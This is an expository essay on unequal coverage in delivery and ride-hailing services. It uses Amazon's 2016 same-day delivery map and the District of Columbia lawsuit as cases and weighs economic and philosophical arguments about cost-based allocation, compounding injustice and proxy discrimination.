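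The company also said that excluded ZIP codes typically had too few members to justify sending vans, and that service would reach them as more people joined, according to MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016). Residents would therefore have to join before getting a benefit that members elsewhere already get for the same $99. The same loop kept zone E unprofitable in the six-zone example. Google had faced similar criticism for building its fiber internet service only in neighborhoods where enough people wanted it, though it later announced plans to connect some public housing projects.

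Roxbury is the best test of Amazon's explanation. It is near the center of Boston, and about 59 percent of its residents were Black and 15 percent white. Amazon served the ZIP codes on every side of it.

Distance cannot easily explain why Roxbury was left out. If a firm delivers to everyone within a fixed distance of a warehouse, its service area is a circle, and a circle that includes places on every side of Roxbury must also include Roxbury. Road layouts distort the circle, and several warehouses could leave a gap between their circles. But *Amazon offers same-day delivery to every Boston neighborhood, except Roxbury* (2016) pointed out that Amazon also delivered to several suburbs beyond the city limits, and one Roxbury resident who had been a Prime member for three years told Bloomberg that the service was available a 15-minute walk away.

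A shortage of members is more plausible, and it can't be ruled out without Amazon's data. It would still be a weaker reason to exclude Roxbury than a neighborhood at the edge of a city. Amazon's couriers were already delivering on all sides of Roxbury, so adding stops there should have cost less than sending a van to an area with equally few members several miles from any other customer. A rule that assesses each ZIP code separately ignores this saving, so coverage depends on where the boundaries are, as it did for zone E.

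Amazon did not defend the exclusion on any of these grounds. Craig Berman, its vice president for global communications, called Roxbury "an anomaly", according to Boston Magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. He told Bloomberg, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero." This may well be true of the inputs to the decision, but the complaint was about the result.

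The other gaps are harder to judge. The Bronx, southern Atlanta and southeastern Washington each lie toward one side of their city, where distance or a lack of couriers could matter more. Income explains part of the pattern, since Prime costs money and the excluded areas were often poor, but *Spatial Fairness* (2024) notes that income differences alone could not explain the disparities Bloomberg found. The rest could reflect differences in membership, warehouse locations chosen years earlier, couriers' preferences, or something else. Amazon's explanation is therefore believable for most of the gaps, but weak for the most conspicuous one.

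### Fifteen days from the report to a citywide promise

On April 26, five days after Bloomberg's report, the Boston mayor's office sent an email saying that Amazon would continue to exclude Roxbury. About three hours later, the office announced that Amazon had reversed its decision. An Amazon spokesman told Darrow that a local carrier would start same-day service there in the "coming weeks".

Amazon then made elected officials similar promises about Chicago's South Side and the Bronx. Representative Bobby Rush of Illinois called for the Federal Trade Commission to investigate, and the Congressional Black Caucus supported the call. On May 6, Amazon extended the promise to every ZIP code in all 27 cities. Wynne-Jones reported in *Amazon To Fill All Racial Gaps In Same-Day Delivery Service* that it was already delivering in Roxbury by then. Vanian reported in *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring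 Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* that Amazon said only "very shortly" for the other areas, because it still had to arrange the extra delivery staff.

As part of the pledge, Amazon said it would not launch same-day delivery in any new region until it had secured a carrier for every ZIP code there. This was a distributional constraint, and the company had not stated it publicly before. Under this rule, a city with one hard-to-serve ZIP code might have to wait longer for any service.

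Amazon's quick reversal shows that covering Roxbury was practical and affordable. The company may still have lost money on the new routes and accepted the loss to end the bad publicity. But Prime as a whole had cost it billions of dollars to maintain, in return for customers' loyalty. A firm willing to lose money on its members in general can't easily argue that each ZIP code has to be profitable.

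Amazon could have found the gap without solving a difficult technical problem, since Bloomberg's team found it with public data. Soper concluded that the data companies rely on "can have biases in it", but Roxbury's exclusion can be explained without biased data. Even if the data on members and distances had been perfectly accurate, the map would still have left Roxbury out, because the stated criteria didn't treat gaps in coverage as a fault.

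### The District of Columbia suit

Washington was one of the cities where Amazon promised full coverage. In June 2022, Amazon stopped using its own branded trucks in two of the city's ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, and gave all deliveries there to outside carriers such as UPS and the Postal Service. Amazon internally called this change an "exclusion". The two ZIP codes lie east of the Anacostia River and include Anacostia, Deanwood and other mostly Black, lower-income neighborhoods.

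The city's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued in December 2024. The figures in the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Ward 7 & 8* show how much service changed:

| Share of Prime packages delivered within two days | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP code 20019 | More than 72% in the two combined | 25% |
| ZIP code 20020 | More than 72% in the two combined | 24% |
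| District-wide | Not given | More than 74% |

This before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than a map from a single year. A year before the change, these neighborhoods received nearly the same service as the rest of the city, so their location and street layout cannot explain the drop. A citywide slowdown cannot explain it either, because two-day deliveries across the District increased over the period.

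The reasons Amazon gave for its 2016 map don't fit these two ZIP codes either, because by those standards both were good candidates for delivery. Hadero (2024) reported in *Lawsuit* that about 48,000 Prime members lived there, nearly half of the population, and that they had ordered more than 4.5 million packages in four years. NBC Miami reported that the ZIP codes were the second and fourth most populous in the city.

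The company gave a different reason. It said there had been "specific and targeted acts" against drivers delivering its packages in the area, and that it had changed its operations solely to protect them. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon sued for excluding DC wards from Prime benefits* (2024) cited a company source who said drivers had been victims of carjackings and armed robberies there several times. It also reported that the two wards containing the ZIP codes, Wards 7 and 8, had the most carjackings in the city in 2023, twice as many as in 2022.

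Danger to drivers is a serious reason that a purely financial objective might have missed, but the public evidence for it is incomplete. The increase in carjackings between 2022 and 2023 came mostly after the decision, so it may explain why Amazon kept the exclusion but not why it began. Amazon published no rate of attacks per delivery that would allow a comparison with other parts of the city. UPS and Postal Service workers continued to deliver on the same streets, although they may have been safer if robbers were targeting Amazon's vans. Even if the danger was real, it is unclear why it justified excluding two entire ZIP codes, at all hours, for nearly four years.

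The attorney general could win the case without settling any of this, because the suit was about deception. The District's Consumer Protection Procedures Act forbids businesses to mislead customers or withhold important information about what they sell. Schwalb's office conceded that companies may change their operations to protect employees, and said that Amazon "has every right to make operational changes". But it alleged that Amazon kept charging $139 a year for fast delivery without telling members or new subscribers in the two ZIP codes that it had withdrawn its fastest service. It also alleged that when members complained, Amazon's representatives told them the delays were "never on purpose".

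A discrimination claim would have raised harder questions, including whether the exclusion disproportionately harmed Black residents and whether driver safety justified it. The deception claim avoided both questions, and it would have been the same if the two ZIP codes had been white and wealthy. The safety defense, even if entirely true, would not rebut it, because a company with a good reason for withdrawing a service can still mislead the people paying for it.

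Amazon denied discriminating against or deceiving anyone. It said it always told customers at checkout when to expect an order, and that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million Prime-eligible products in the two ZIP codes within two days. Customers could see from the checkout date that a particular parcel would be slow, but someone deciding whether to buy a year's membership would not learn from it that slow delivery was now the policy for their address. The 1.5 million figure is compatible with the city's percentages, because it counts products rather than packages and Amazon gave no total for comparison.

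The case ended in a settlement on October 1, 2026. The local blog PoPville published the attorney general's announcement (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *DC AG*). Amazon agreed to pay $8.25 million, including $7.25 million in refunds to members and $1 million in penalties to the city. Affected residents will recover nearly half of the fees they paid during the exclusion. Amazon had already ended the exclusion in April 2026, and the announcement does not explain why.

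Under the legal theory of the case, members were entitled to honest information about the service. The settlement therefore compensates those who didn't get it and includes safeguards so that customers in the District can make informed decisions if Amazon excludes an area again. As the attorney general described it, the agreement leaves Amazon free to exclude more areas. If the company had announced its decision openly in 2022, much of the case against it would have disappeared, but residents would still have waited longer for their parcels.

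Disclosure can help indirectly, since publicity alone brought same-day service to Roxbury. It took much longer in Washington, where Amazon had not published the exclusion and residents knew only that their own parcels were late. The 2022 decision was also less of an oversight than the 2016 map. By Amazon's own account, it was a "deliberate choice" made for a stated purpose, and the company had already faced public criticism over the same quadrant of the city.

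### When the service reaches everyone but some people wait longer

Amazon's 2016 map had hard boundaries, whereas ride-hailing services such as Uber and Lyft usually accept requests from almost anywhere. In 2018, transport researcher Anne Brown found that Lyft had reached neighborhoods containing 99.8 percent of Los Angeles County's population, with no evidence that it excluded any area because of who lived there, METRO Magazine reported. A map like Bloomberg's would have shown almost no gaps in Lyft's coverage.

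Even so, waiting times can differ. Brown's team also took test rides and found that drivers' biases on the apps delayed Black riders' trips but did not prevent them, whereas taxi drivers' discrimination often did. Fortune (2018) compared the results with a 2016 study in which Black passengers waited as much as 35 percent longer than white passengers and had far more cancellations. Such a gap could come from drivers rejecting riders because of race, or from a shortage of cars near where Black riders live. These causes need different remedies, but simply comparing average waits does not separate them.

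In 2024, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used data on real trips to simulate ride-hailing in Chicago and separate the effect of driver discrimination from the effect of where riders live. Black riders had up to twice as many cancellations in controlled experiments, and the researchers estimated that a little over 3 percent of drivers would have to discriminate to produce those gaps. In the simulation, those drivers added less than a minute to Black riders' average wait, because the app quickly found another car. When the researchers assumed that no driver discriminated, Black riders still waited about 50 percent longer on average because of where they lived.

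In Chicago, most of the gap came from residential segregation combined with a dispatch system that sends nearby cars. The result depends on a simulation and covers one of the most segregated cities in the country. Still, it is some of the clearest evidence that an allocation system can produce a large racial gap without prejudice in its software or its workers.

Drivers' pay helps explain why cars are scarce in some places. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*, analyzed Chicago trip records from 2018 to 2023. The records don't identify drivers, so the researchers used an algorithm to assemble separate trips into plausible working days. Drivers in central Chicago and around the airports earned substantially more than those in outlying areas, and groups of drivers in low-demand areas had significantly lower earnings. Drivers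 therefore have good reason to leave the neighborhoods where passengers already wait longest. This pay gap depends partly on the fares and bonuses that the companies set.

The pattern also appears outside American cities. *HCRide* (2025), a study of ride-hailing in Shenzhen, China, used more than a million orders to compare average waits in 491 regions during rush hours and at midday. It reports large differences between regions, such as the business district and the suburbs, and within the same region at different times. A map of service at one time of day can therefore mislead, since a neighborhood with poor service at 8 a.m. may have good service at noon.

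Self-driving fleets remove drivers' prejudices and pay as possible causes of unequal service. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) simulates such fleets in three cities, using three methods to coordinate the vehicles. For each trip, the researchers calculated the delay relative to empty roads and subtracted the delay predicted by the trip's length. They then grouped the remaining delays by taxi zone.

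Under all three methods and in all three cities, trips from certain clusters of neighboring zones were repeatedly slower than expected. The zone where a trip began mattered more than the one where it ended, and the inequality grew as more vehicles competed for the same roads. A fleet could therefore look fair when tested on a quiet day but be much less fair on a busy one. Whether these differences between places are also differences between racial or income groups depends on who lives in the slow zones.

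Evidence on groceries mostly concerns who uses delivery rather than who can get it. *Exposure to infection when accessing groceries reveals racial and socioeconomic inequities* reports a survey of Boston residents early in the COVID-19 pandemic. On average, white respondents had groceries delivered on 1.20 days a week and went to the store on 1.51, while Black respondents had groceries delivered on 0.90 days and went to the store on 2.07. Richer households also ordered more deliveries. The survey can't show whether Black and poorer households used delivery less because they lacked coverage, could not afford the fees, or preferred to shop in person.

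Payment rules can exclude people from grocery delivery even when a grocer already serves their street. WIC is a federal program that helps low-income pregnant women, new mothers and young children buy food. *Food delivery services for enhancing participation in the Special Supplemental Nutrition Program* compared participation in November 2024 and September 2025, and reported that only two of the 50 states had active online ordering or delivery for WIC benefits. In the other 48, a mother could live where a grocer delivers and still have to go to the store to use her benefits.

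## The case for keeping the objective on cost

Unequal coverage does not by itself show that a firm chose the wrong objective. Serving zones E and F would cost the six-zone delivery firm $85 a day, and many economists would advise against it. They may still care about the people who live there, but they think a society that wants to help those residents should do it with taxes and cash, and let the firm concentrate on delivering parcels cheaply.

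*Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the best-known statement of this position. The paper is about legal rules, such as how much a court should award after an accident, but its reasoning extends to any rule that somebody might bend to help the poor, including a law requiring the firm to serve every zone.

### Why bending a rule costs more than a tax

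Taxes discourage work, so a government will redistribute less than it otherwise would. Kaplow and Shavell argue that using other rules to make up some of the difference would discourage work too, because people deciding whether to work harder care how much of the extra dollar they will keep, regardless of who takes the rest.

Suppose high earners pay 30 percent in income tax, and a legal rule that favors the poor takes another 1 percent of their income, so they lose 31 cents of each extra dollar. If the government drops that rule and raises the tax to 31 percent, high earners still lose 31 cents and work as much as before, and the poor can receive the same amount of money. The change also ends the harm the rule caused in the area it governed.

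A longer example quantifies the damage. When everyone pays for the harm they cause, each person's expected accident costs, including precautions, are $1,000. A court then starts charging rich injurers more than the harm they cause and poor injurers less, so the rich take too much care and the poor too little. Accident costs now rise linearly with income, from $500 for someone with no income to $2,000 for someone earning $100,000. Income above $10,000 is also taxed at 20 percent, and people below that level receive payments.

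Kaplow and Shavell restore the original rule and set a new tax at each income level:

new tax = old tax + accident costs under the bent rule − $1,000

| Income | Accident costs plus tax, bent rule | Accident costs plus tax, original rule |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $500 − $2,000 = −$1,500 | $1,000 − $2,500 = −$1,500 |
| $50,000 | $1,250 + $8,000 = $9,250 | $1,000 + $8,250 = $9,250 |
| $100,000 | $2,000 + $18,000 = $20,000 | $1,000 + $19,000 = $20,000 |

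Nobody's total changes, so nobody has a reason to work less. But if incomes are spread evenly between zero and $100,000, the government now collects an average of $8,250 per person instead of $8,000. The extra $250 is what the bent rule wasted on misdirected precautions. The government can give it back and leave everyone better off.

Changing legal rules to favor the poor also raises practical objections. Kaplow and Shavell point out in *Should Legal Rules Favor the Poor?* (2000) that a legal rule often affects only the few people involved in a dispute, that both sides of a dispute include richer and poorer people, and that businesses can cancel the intended benefit by adjusting their prices.

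Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged some exceptions to this argument from the start. For example, it might make sense to penalize yachting because it takes up time that rich people could spend working. By the same logic, the law should treat private jets leniently because they save rich people time. *When Should the Legal System Help Redistribute Income?* (Goldin and Liscow, 2026) adds other conditions, including tax evasion and legal incentives that people fail to notice. *Law and the New Dynamic Public Finance* (Hemel) finds further roles for non-tax law once economists allow for earnings and government policies that change over time. Still, even critics such as Logue, Avraham and Fortus, in *Revisiting the Roles of Legal Rules and Tax Rules in Income Redistribution* (2004), generally prefer to reduce income inequality mainly through taxes and transfers.

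### Leaving out E and F

If the city orders the firm to serve all six zones and the firm recovers the $85 from its customers in A to D, each of their 1,650 daily orders will cost about 5 cents more. This is effectively a poorly targeted tax, because a poor household in D pays it and a rich household in E benefits. An income tax could collect from everyone with a high income, including people who never order a parcel, and could fund help for poor people in all six zones.

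The alternative is to leave E and F out and pay their residents if society decides it owes them something. Split among 20,000 people, $85 a day is $1.55 each per year. If the residents would rather have the $1.55 than the service, running the vans is a waste.

Customers in E might well prefer the service, however, and if so, Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports the firm less than it first appears to. Kaplow and Shavell defend efficient rules, and efficiency includes what customers gain as well as what the firm spends, but the firm's objective includes only its own earnings. The firm loses 10 cents on each order in E and 30 cents on each order in F. If customers in E value each delivery at an average of 15 cents more than they pay, serving E creates more value than it uses up, so leaving E out would be inefficient even for someone who cared nothing about distribution.

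A defender of the cost objective would tell the firm to add a surcharge in zone E and see whether enough customers pay it. If they do, a firm that cares only about earnings will serve E without being told to. The surcharge would have to exceed 10 cents if it deterred some customers, because the cost of each delivery rises as orders fall. The firm would also be charging more in a mostly Black zone, much as savings and loans once asked for larger down payments in neighborhoods they considered risky.

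The work-incentive part of the argument hardly applies here, because coverage depends on address and a resident of E who gets a raise keeps the service. The case against serving E and F therefore rests on the cost of the vans and on how poorly the benefit is targeted.

The argument also doesn't justify the firm's ignorance of whom it leaves out. Kaplow and Shavell say that studying the distributive effects of legal rules may still be important, because tax policymakers need to know about them. Policymakers have to know that the residents of E and F have no service before they can decide whether to compensate them.

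### What a firm owes, and what a manager answers for

Even if society owes the residents of E and F something, the delivery firm may not. A competitor that delivers nowhere owes them nothing, and it would be odd if this firm came to owe E something by starting a service in A. On this view, a firm's duty to its customers is to tell them what they will get before they pay, and then provide it. The District of Columbia's suit against Amazon relied on this kind of duty, not on a right to equal coverage. Corporate law lends the view some support. *Redistribution For Realists* (Liscow 2022) quotes two legal scholars who wrote in 2001 that there was "no longer any serious competitor" to the idea that corporate law should mainly aim to increase long-term shareholder value.

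This narrow duty suits a firm whose customers can go elsewhere, but not the FHA, which used public authority and so owed Black citizens as much as it owed white ones. A company with an exclusive city license, or one that has driven the local shops out of business, falls in between. A firm that avoided zones because of their residents' race couldn't appeal to the narrow duty either, since cost would no longer be its objective.

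A simple objective also makes it easier to hold the manager accountable. If the owners expect $995 a day and the manager earns $910, something has gone wrong. If they have also asked the manager to "be fair to every neighborhood", the missing $85 could be the cost of serving E and F or the result of bad routing, and the manager can blame fairness either way. The American and Canadian transport plans that endorsed equity without specifying it had a similar weakness.

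But this objection applies to vague goals, and a distributional constraint can be exact. If the owners require service in all six zones, the best possible result is $910. A manager who earns $880 is $30 short, so the owners can judge performance as easily as before.

### When nobody makes the payment

Critics most commonly accept the economic argument but deny that the transfers will happen. Kaplow and Shavell show that the government *could* change taxes so that nobody loses from an efficient rule. If it doesn't, the poor lose whatever a rule adjusted in their favor would have given them.

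Liscow thinks public opinion makes the payment unlikely. People judge each policy area separately, and many resist redistribution through taxes because they think they deserve what they earn, but support it for food, housing or transport. In one survey experiment, Americans' support for a $2,000 transfer to poor people was 29 percentage points higher when recipients could spend the money only on healthcare, food and housing than when they could spend it on anything. Liscow estimates that the tax code does about one-ninth of the redistribution needed to maximize welfare through taxes alone, and recommends modest redistribution across many policy areas instead.

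Transport spending shows how an efficient rule can favor the rich if the government doesn't compensate poorer people. Under the federal guidelines that Liscow describes, an hour saved was worth $25 for bus riders and $63 for air travelers, because air travelers earn more. Saving 400 hours at an airport therefore counted for slightly more than saving 1,000 hours on buses. In theory, the government could tax the air travelers to compensate the bus riders, but it could also build the airport project and compensate nobody.

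In *Redistribution with Political Constraints*, Weisbach (2024) defends Kaplow and Shavell by arguing that the tax and transfer system responds to inequality. Congress passed 62 major income tax laws between 1980 and 2019, and legislators almost always had tables showing who would gain and lose. From 1979 to 2014, real income per person in the poorer half of the population grew by 26.9 percent before taxes and transfers and 59.3 percent after them. For the top 1 percent, the figures were 157.1 and 104.6 percent. Weisbach concedes that no one can tell whether Congress was responding to legal rules or to other causes of inequality, such as new technology.

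These findings are compatible with Liscow's. Taxes and transfers can redistribute much more than they used to and still fall far short of an ideal, especially since the ideal depends on a judgment about how much they should redistribute.

Weisbach also argues that legal rules should not redistribute even if taxes fail to adjust, because rules that can favor the poor can also favor the rich. The FHA's use of its discretion against Black borrowers supports this concern. Weisbach adds that when power changes hands, the transfers may cancel out while the waste accumulates. If one government moves $100 to the poor and wastes $10 in the process, and the next moves it back and wastes another $10, society has lost $20 with no net redistribution.

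National totals, though, do not show whether the residents of E and F are compensated. An income tax treats people with the same income alike, so it cannot compensate someone in E without also paying an equally poor person in C who has the service. Weisbach recognizes this as a separate objection and sets it aside. A defender could say that such differences even out because a neighborhood that loses from one rule will gain from another. That is plausible if the losses are scattered at random, but much less so if the same neighborhoods are expensive for many firms to serve.

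### Goods that money replaces badly

Another objection is that cash, even when it is paid, may not be an adequate substitute for the good. Kaplow and Shavell take the standard economic view that cash is better than free housing of the same market value because people can choose what to buy with it, though they allow that others may have paternalistic reasons for preferring the housing.

For most parcels they are probably right, because a resident of E can wait two days or go to a shop. The reply is much stronger for emergency care or a donor organ. It also has some force wherever a service is affordable only if many people use it. Delivery in E costs $4.00 per order at 250 orders a day, but it would cost a household almost $5.00 if it placed the only order in the zone. Cash helps each resident pay for delivery but doesn't organize the other 249 orders that keep the cost at $4.00.

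Defenders can reasonably answer that the city should subsidize the service. If the city paid the firm a little over 10 cents per order in E and 30 cents in F, the firm would add both zones while still pursuing only earnings, and the public would bear the cost. Kaplow and Shavell rank taxes on particular purchases below the income tax but above inefficient legal rules, and treat subsidies for particular purchases as analogous. The city would still have to decide that E and F should have the service, so the subsidy moves the distributional decision from the firm to the city.

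### Exclusion as a matter of standing

Many philosophers of equality would also accept compensation in principle. Arneson (1999) describes a common view that justice should remove, as far as possible, the effects of bad luck that people did nothing to cause. If living in E is bad luck of this kind, a large enough payment might make up for it.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (1999) rejects this account. She sees equality primarily as a relationship between people, rather than a pattern of income. People are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept, and when nobody dominates, exploits or marginalizes anyone else. The distribution of goods matters largely because it affects those relationships. She argues that the remedy must also fit the wrong, because "private satisfactions cannot make up for public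 oppression."

On this relational view, exclusion affects more than people's income and consumption. This explains why a check would have been a poor remedy for exclusion by the FHA, whose manual listed Black neighbors among the hazards to a property. A payment could even make matters worse if, to claim it, residents had to present themselves as people nobody wanted to serve.

An economist could respond by adding humiliation to the calculation as another cost. That would give the firm or the city a reason to avoid humiliating people, but it would imply that enough money could make up for an inferior status, which Anderson denies. A defender of the cost objective might also say that the duties of equality belong to citizens acting through a democratic state, not to a parcel company. This narrows Anderson's reply but does not defeat it, because Anderson regards private domination as a violation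 of freedom even when people have agreed to it.

The relational argument is weaker for same-day parcels than for mortgages. Anderson wants to guarantee only a limited range of goods, and a person can take full part in public life while waiting two days for a parcel. If the firm told residents of E that it loses 10 cents on every order there, and applied the same test everywhere, many could accept the reason even if they disliked the result. They would have a stronger complaint if the firm gave no reason, or if same-day delivery were one of many services missing from E. Relational equality therefore always requires a justification that excluded residents could accept, but it requires delivery only where going without it would mark them as inferior.

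### Costs with a history

The final reply is about where the costs come from. Zone E needs only 25 more orders a day to break even. If decades of denied credit left its residents with less to spend, and so reduced orders by that amount, then earlier exclusion caused the loss that justifies excluding E.

Kaplow and Shavell do not try to answer the claim that people are owed compensation for a wrong. They say in a footnote that their subject is the overall distribution of income or wealth and not "entitlement to payment based on desert". Someone who claims compensation is asking for payment of a debt, so showing that the income tax helps the poor more cheaply does not refute the claim. The amount owed is hard to prove, because researchers still disagree about redlining's lasting effects.

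Defenders of the cost objective can agree that compensation is owed but argue that the firm does not owe it. The federal government ran the FHA, and the firm's owners and its customers in A to D may have had nothing to do with it. Deliveries would also be a crude way to compensate people. They would reach the 2,000 residents of E who are not Black and do nothing for the 6,000 Black residents of A to D, some of whose families the FHA may have turned away. Direct payments could match the harm more closely, but eligibility would have to depend on family history or address as well as income.

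This argument is strong on who should pay for the past but less convincing on what the firm does now. If an old injustice raised costs in some zones, a firm that ranks zones by cost may compound that injustice even though it did not cause it. A government payment to the residents would not clearly excuse the firm.

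## The case for removing location from the data

If past injustice made a neighborhood expensive to serve, an allocation system will reproduce the effects of that injustice even if its data about the neighborhood is accurate. One response is to forbid the system to use location data. People who favor this usually start with the ZIP code, because it correlates with race in many American cities and is easy for a lender or insurer to delete. The moral argument for deleting it is fairly good, but the results are mostly disappointing.

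### Acting on the traces of a wrong

The moral argument comes from the legal scholar Deborah Hellman. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, imagines Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abused women are more likely than others to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that sets accurate rates will charge Amy more. The insurer had nothing to do with the abuse, but it has now given the abuse a financial cost as well. Hellman calls this compounding an injustice. Her argument against it has four steps:

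1. Someone has suffered an injustice, which has left effects such as poor health or a low income.
2. A person or institution takes the injustice, or one of its immediate effects, as a reason to treat the victim worse.
3. That treatment deepens the harm or makes it last longer.
4. Whoever does this bears some responsibility for the added harm, and so has a moral reason not to do it.

The second step also covers decisions made without knowing about the injustice in a particular case. Hellman's next example is Aliyah, who went to a school that the state had unjustly underfunded and lacks the skills employers want. An employer who turns her down is reacting to her lack of skills and may know nothing about the school. Hellman still counts this as compounding, because employers choose their own criteria and know that injustice has left some applicants with poor skills.

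Where police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, arrest records exaggerate how much crime happens there, and correcting the records would make predictions both fairer and more accurate. But better data would not help Aliyah, because she does lack the skills and Amy is at higher risk.

Other considerations can outweigh the reason in step four. Hellman concedes that it may matter only in close cases, such as an applicant who falls just short of qualifying for a loan. Good evidence that injustice caused a particular disadvantage is enough, without proof, but the reason gets weaker as the evidence does. Competition is a bigger practical problem, because an insurer that charges Amy the average rate may lose its other customers to cheaper rivals. Hellman therefore suggests that a law may have to bind all insurers, and cites a count of 42 states that ban at least some insurance discrimination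 against victims of domestic violence.

Zone E in the delivery example fits the argument imperfectly. Even if the past denial of credit helps explain why E gets too few orders, the causal chain is longer than the one from Aliyah's school to her skills, and Hellman does not say how immediate an effect has to be. A slow parcel is also a much smaller harm than a lost job. But the firm would give up only 10 cents an order to serve E, so even a weak reason might be enough, while Zone F, at 30 cents an order, needs a stronger one.

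### Would the evidence still count in a just world?

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) think Hellman's argument condemns too much. They compare two systems for deciding where to send police. One uses past crime data to predict which neighborhoods will have crime, and the other uses cameras, spread evenly across the city, to find crimes that have just been reported. Both send more officers to minority neighborhoods, where segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime, and both expose innocent residents to more stops and searches. Both therefore compound injustice in Hellman's sense, yet the cameras seem less unfair.

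Loi and colleagues explain the difference with a counterfactual test of whether the evidence would still be a good guide in a similar world without the injustice. A camera would still show who committed a crime, but a neighborhood's crime history would be much less informative to police because crime would be more evenly spread.

A delivery firm could apply the four-step test to a decision to avoid zone F based on its crime rate over the past ten years.

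1. *Find out why the evidence is informative.* Past crime in F predicts attacks on drivers because the conditions that produced it are still there.
2. *Ask whether injustice is part of the explanation.* Loi and colleagues trace a path from redlining through segregation, disinvestment, underfunded schools and scarce jobs to concentrated poverty and crime.
3. *Imagine a similar world without that injustice.* F would probably have no more crime than other zones, so its address would say little about the danger to drivers.
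4. *Check whether the evidence would still be informative.* It would not, so it fails the test.

Other safety rules would pass, such as suspending evening deliveries on one street after two robberies there in a week. *Evidence Without Injustice* accepts a similar prediction based on a run of break-ins on a single block. A safety rule for a busy train station would also pass, because crowds attract pickpockets in any society. For Amazon, recent attacks on its drivers would be acceptable evidence for changing particular routes, but its blanket exclusion of two Washington ZIP codes relied on something closer to the area's general reputation for crime and would probably fail.

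Loi and colleagues say that failing the test calls for more caution about using the evidence to impose burdens, and gives an extra reason to use it to help. For example, patients without stable housing may do badly on a scarce drug because they miss appointments. A hospital could use that prediction to refuse them the drug or to arrange transport for them. Likewise, a delivery firm could send drivers to F in pairs or only in daylight. It would need the crime data to know where to take these precautions, so failing the test doesn't mean that it should delete the data.

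Imagining a society without its entire history of injustice is speculative, as Loi and colleagues admit, though they say reasonable confidence is enough. They are fairly confident that ZIP codes would not predict creditworthiness in a society without segregation. This seems too strong, because houses on the same street tend to cost about the same. People with similar incomes might therefore still live near one another, and ZIP codes would keep some of their predictive value. The test allows only a yes or no answer, but often the answer will be that a variable would predict less well than it does now.

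The two theories disagree about cost per order. For Hellman, using an accurate cost can still carry forward a past injustice. But cost per order appears to pass the counterfactual test, because sparse orders would cost more to deliver in any society, whatever made them sparse. *Evidence Without Injustice* applies similar reasoning to a drug that works less well in people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors may take the diabetes into account even though injustice made the disease more common in some communities. The test could therefore allow the firm to use the measured cost of delivering to a ZIP code, but not to use the ZIP code itself to forecast low demand.

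### What makes a feature a proxy

Critics often say that location is a proxy for race, but they can mean different things. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, distinguishes three senses of "proxy". A proxy may be a feature that predicts who belongs to a group, one whose pattern results from past treatment of the group, or one that somebody chose in order to target the group. These senses often coincide, but a feature can fit one without fitting the others.

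| Feature | Predicts membership | Results from past treatment | Chosen to target the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delivery firm's zones (race) | Yes | Largely | No |
| MetLife's city areas in the 1960s (race) | Yes | Largely | Apparently |
| Veteran status in Massachusetts state hiring (sex) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Joining an online support group for a genetic disease (genes) | Yes | Probably not | No |

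At about the time insurers stopped asking applicants their race, the life insurer MetLife began dividing cities into areas, and it applied stricter criteria in the minority areas. According to ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas*, New York's insurance regulators documented this, and in 2002 MetLife agreed to pay as much as $160 million in compensation.

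The Massachusetts example comes from a 1979 Supreme Court case about a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs. Nearly 98 percent of veterans were men, because the military had barred women from most positions. The Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination under the Constitution only if legislators had adopted it because it would hurt women, not merely even though it would.

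Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use a narrower version of the predictive sense, in which a neutral rule becomes proxy discrimination when it is useful at least partly because it disadvantages the protected group. Membership of the support group helps a life insurer predict claims because members tend to have the gene. If the insurer knew who had the gene, membership would add almost nothing to the prediction. Cost per order in zone E, however, would predict the firm's losses just as well if the firm knew every resident's race, so it is not a proxy in this sense.

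How much a firm would have to delete depends on the definition of a proxy. If only deliberate targeting counts, the delivery firm has nothing to remove. If history counts, it would have to remove the zones and probably also income, order volume and cost. If any correlation counts, very little would be left. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, warns that there are so many ways to measure association that an auditor could "go proxy fishing" and call almost any feature a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a law review article, notes that online purchases or membership of a digital community may track race more closely than ZIP codes do. It argues that in practice programmers decide what to remove by their own intuitions about race.

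Hellman thinks all three senses are reasonable descriptions and that the useful question is when to treat a feature as if it were race itself. The answer depends on why the law protects race. Hellman thinks it does so mainly because treating people differently by race tends to demean them. By that standard, a ZIP code in lending is plausibly a proxy because people associate it with redlining, though Hellman considers it a close case. MIT Technology Review's headline about the 2016 map, "Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?", suggests that delivery maps may have acquired some of the same meaning.

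### Why deleting the zone changes nothing

In the delivery example, someone guessing whether each resident is Black without knowing their zone would do best to guess "not Black" every time, which would be right for 37,000 of the 60,000 residents, or 62 percent. Someone who knew the zone would do best to guess "Black" in E and F and "not Black" elsewhere, which would be right for 51,000, or 85 percent. Zone is therefore a strong proxy for race in the predictive sense, and a manager who wanted a race-neutral system might well delete it.

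Suppose the manager removes location from the data but keeps the cost per order. The firm never used the names of the zones. It serves any area where an order costs less than $3.90, so it still serves A to D, leaves out E and F, and earns $995 a day. Each zone also has a different cost, so anybody who knew the costs could guess residents' race with the same 85 percent accuracy as before. Deleting the costs wouldn't help either, because the firm could calculate them from the number of orders.

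Information about a protected characteristic is present in several features at once, so it survives the removal of any one of them. Computer scientists call this redundant encoding. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives it as the reason leaving out race or sex, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, doesn't work.

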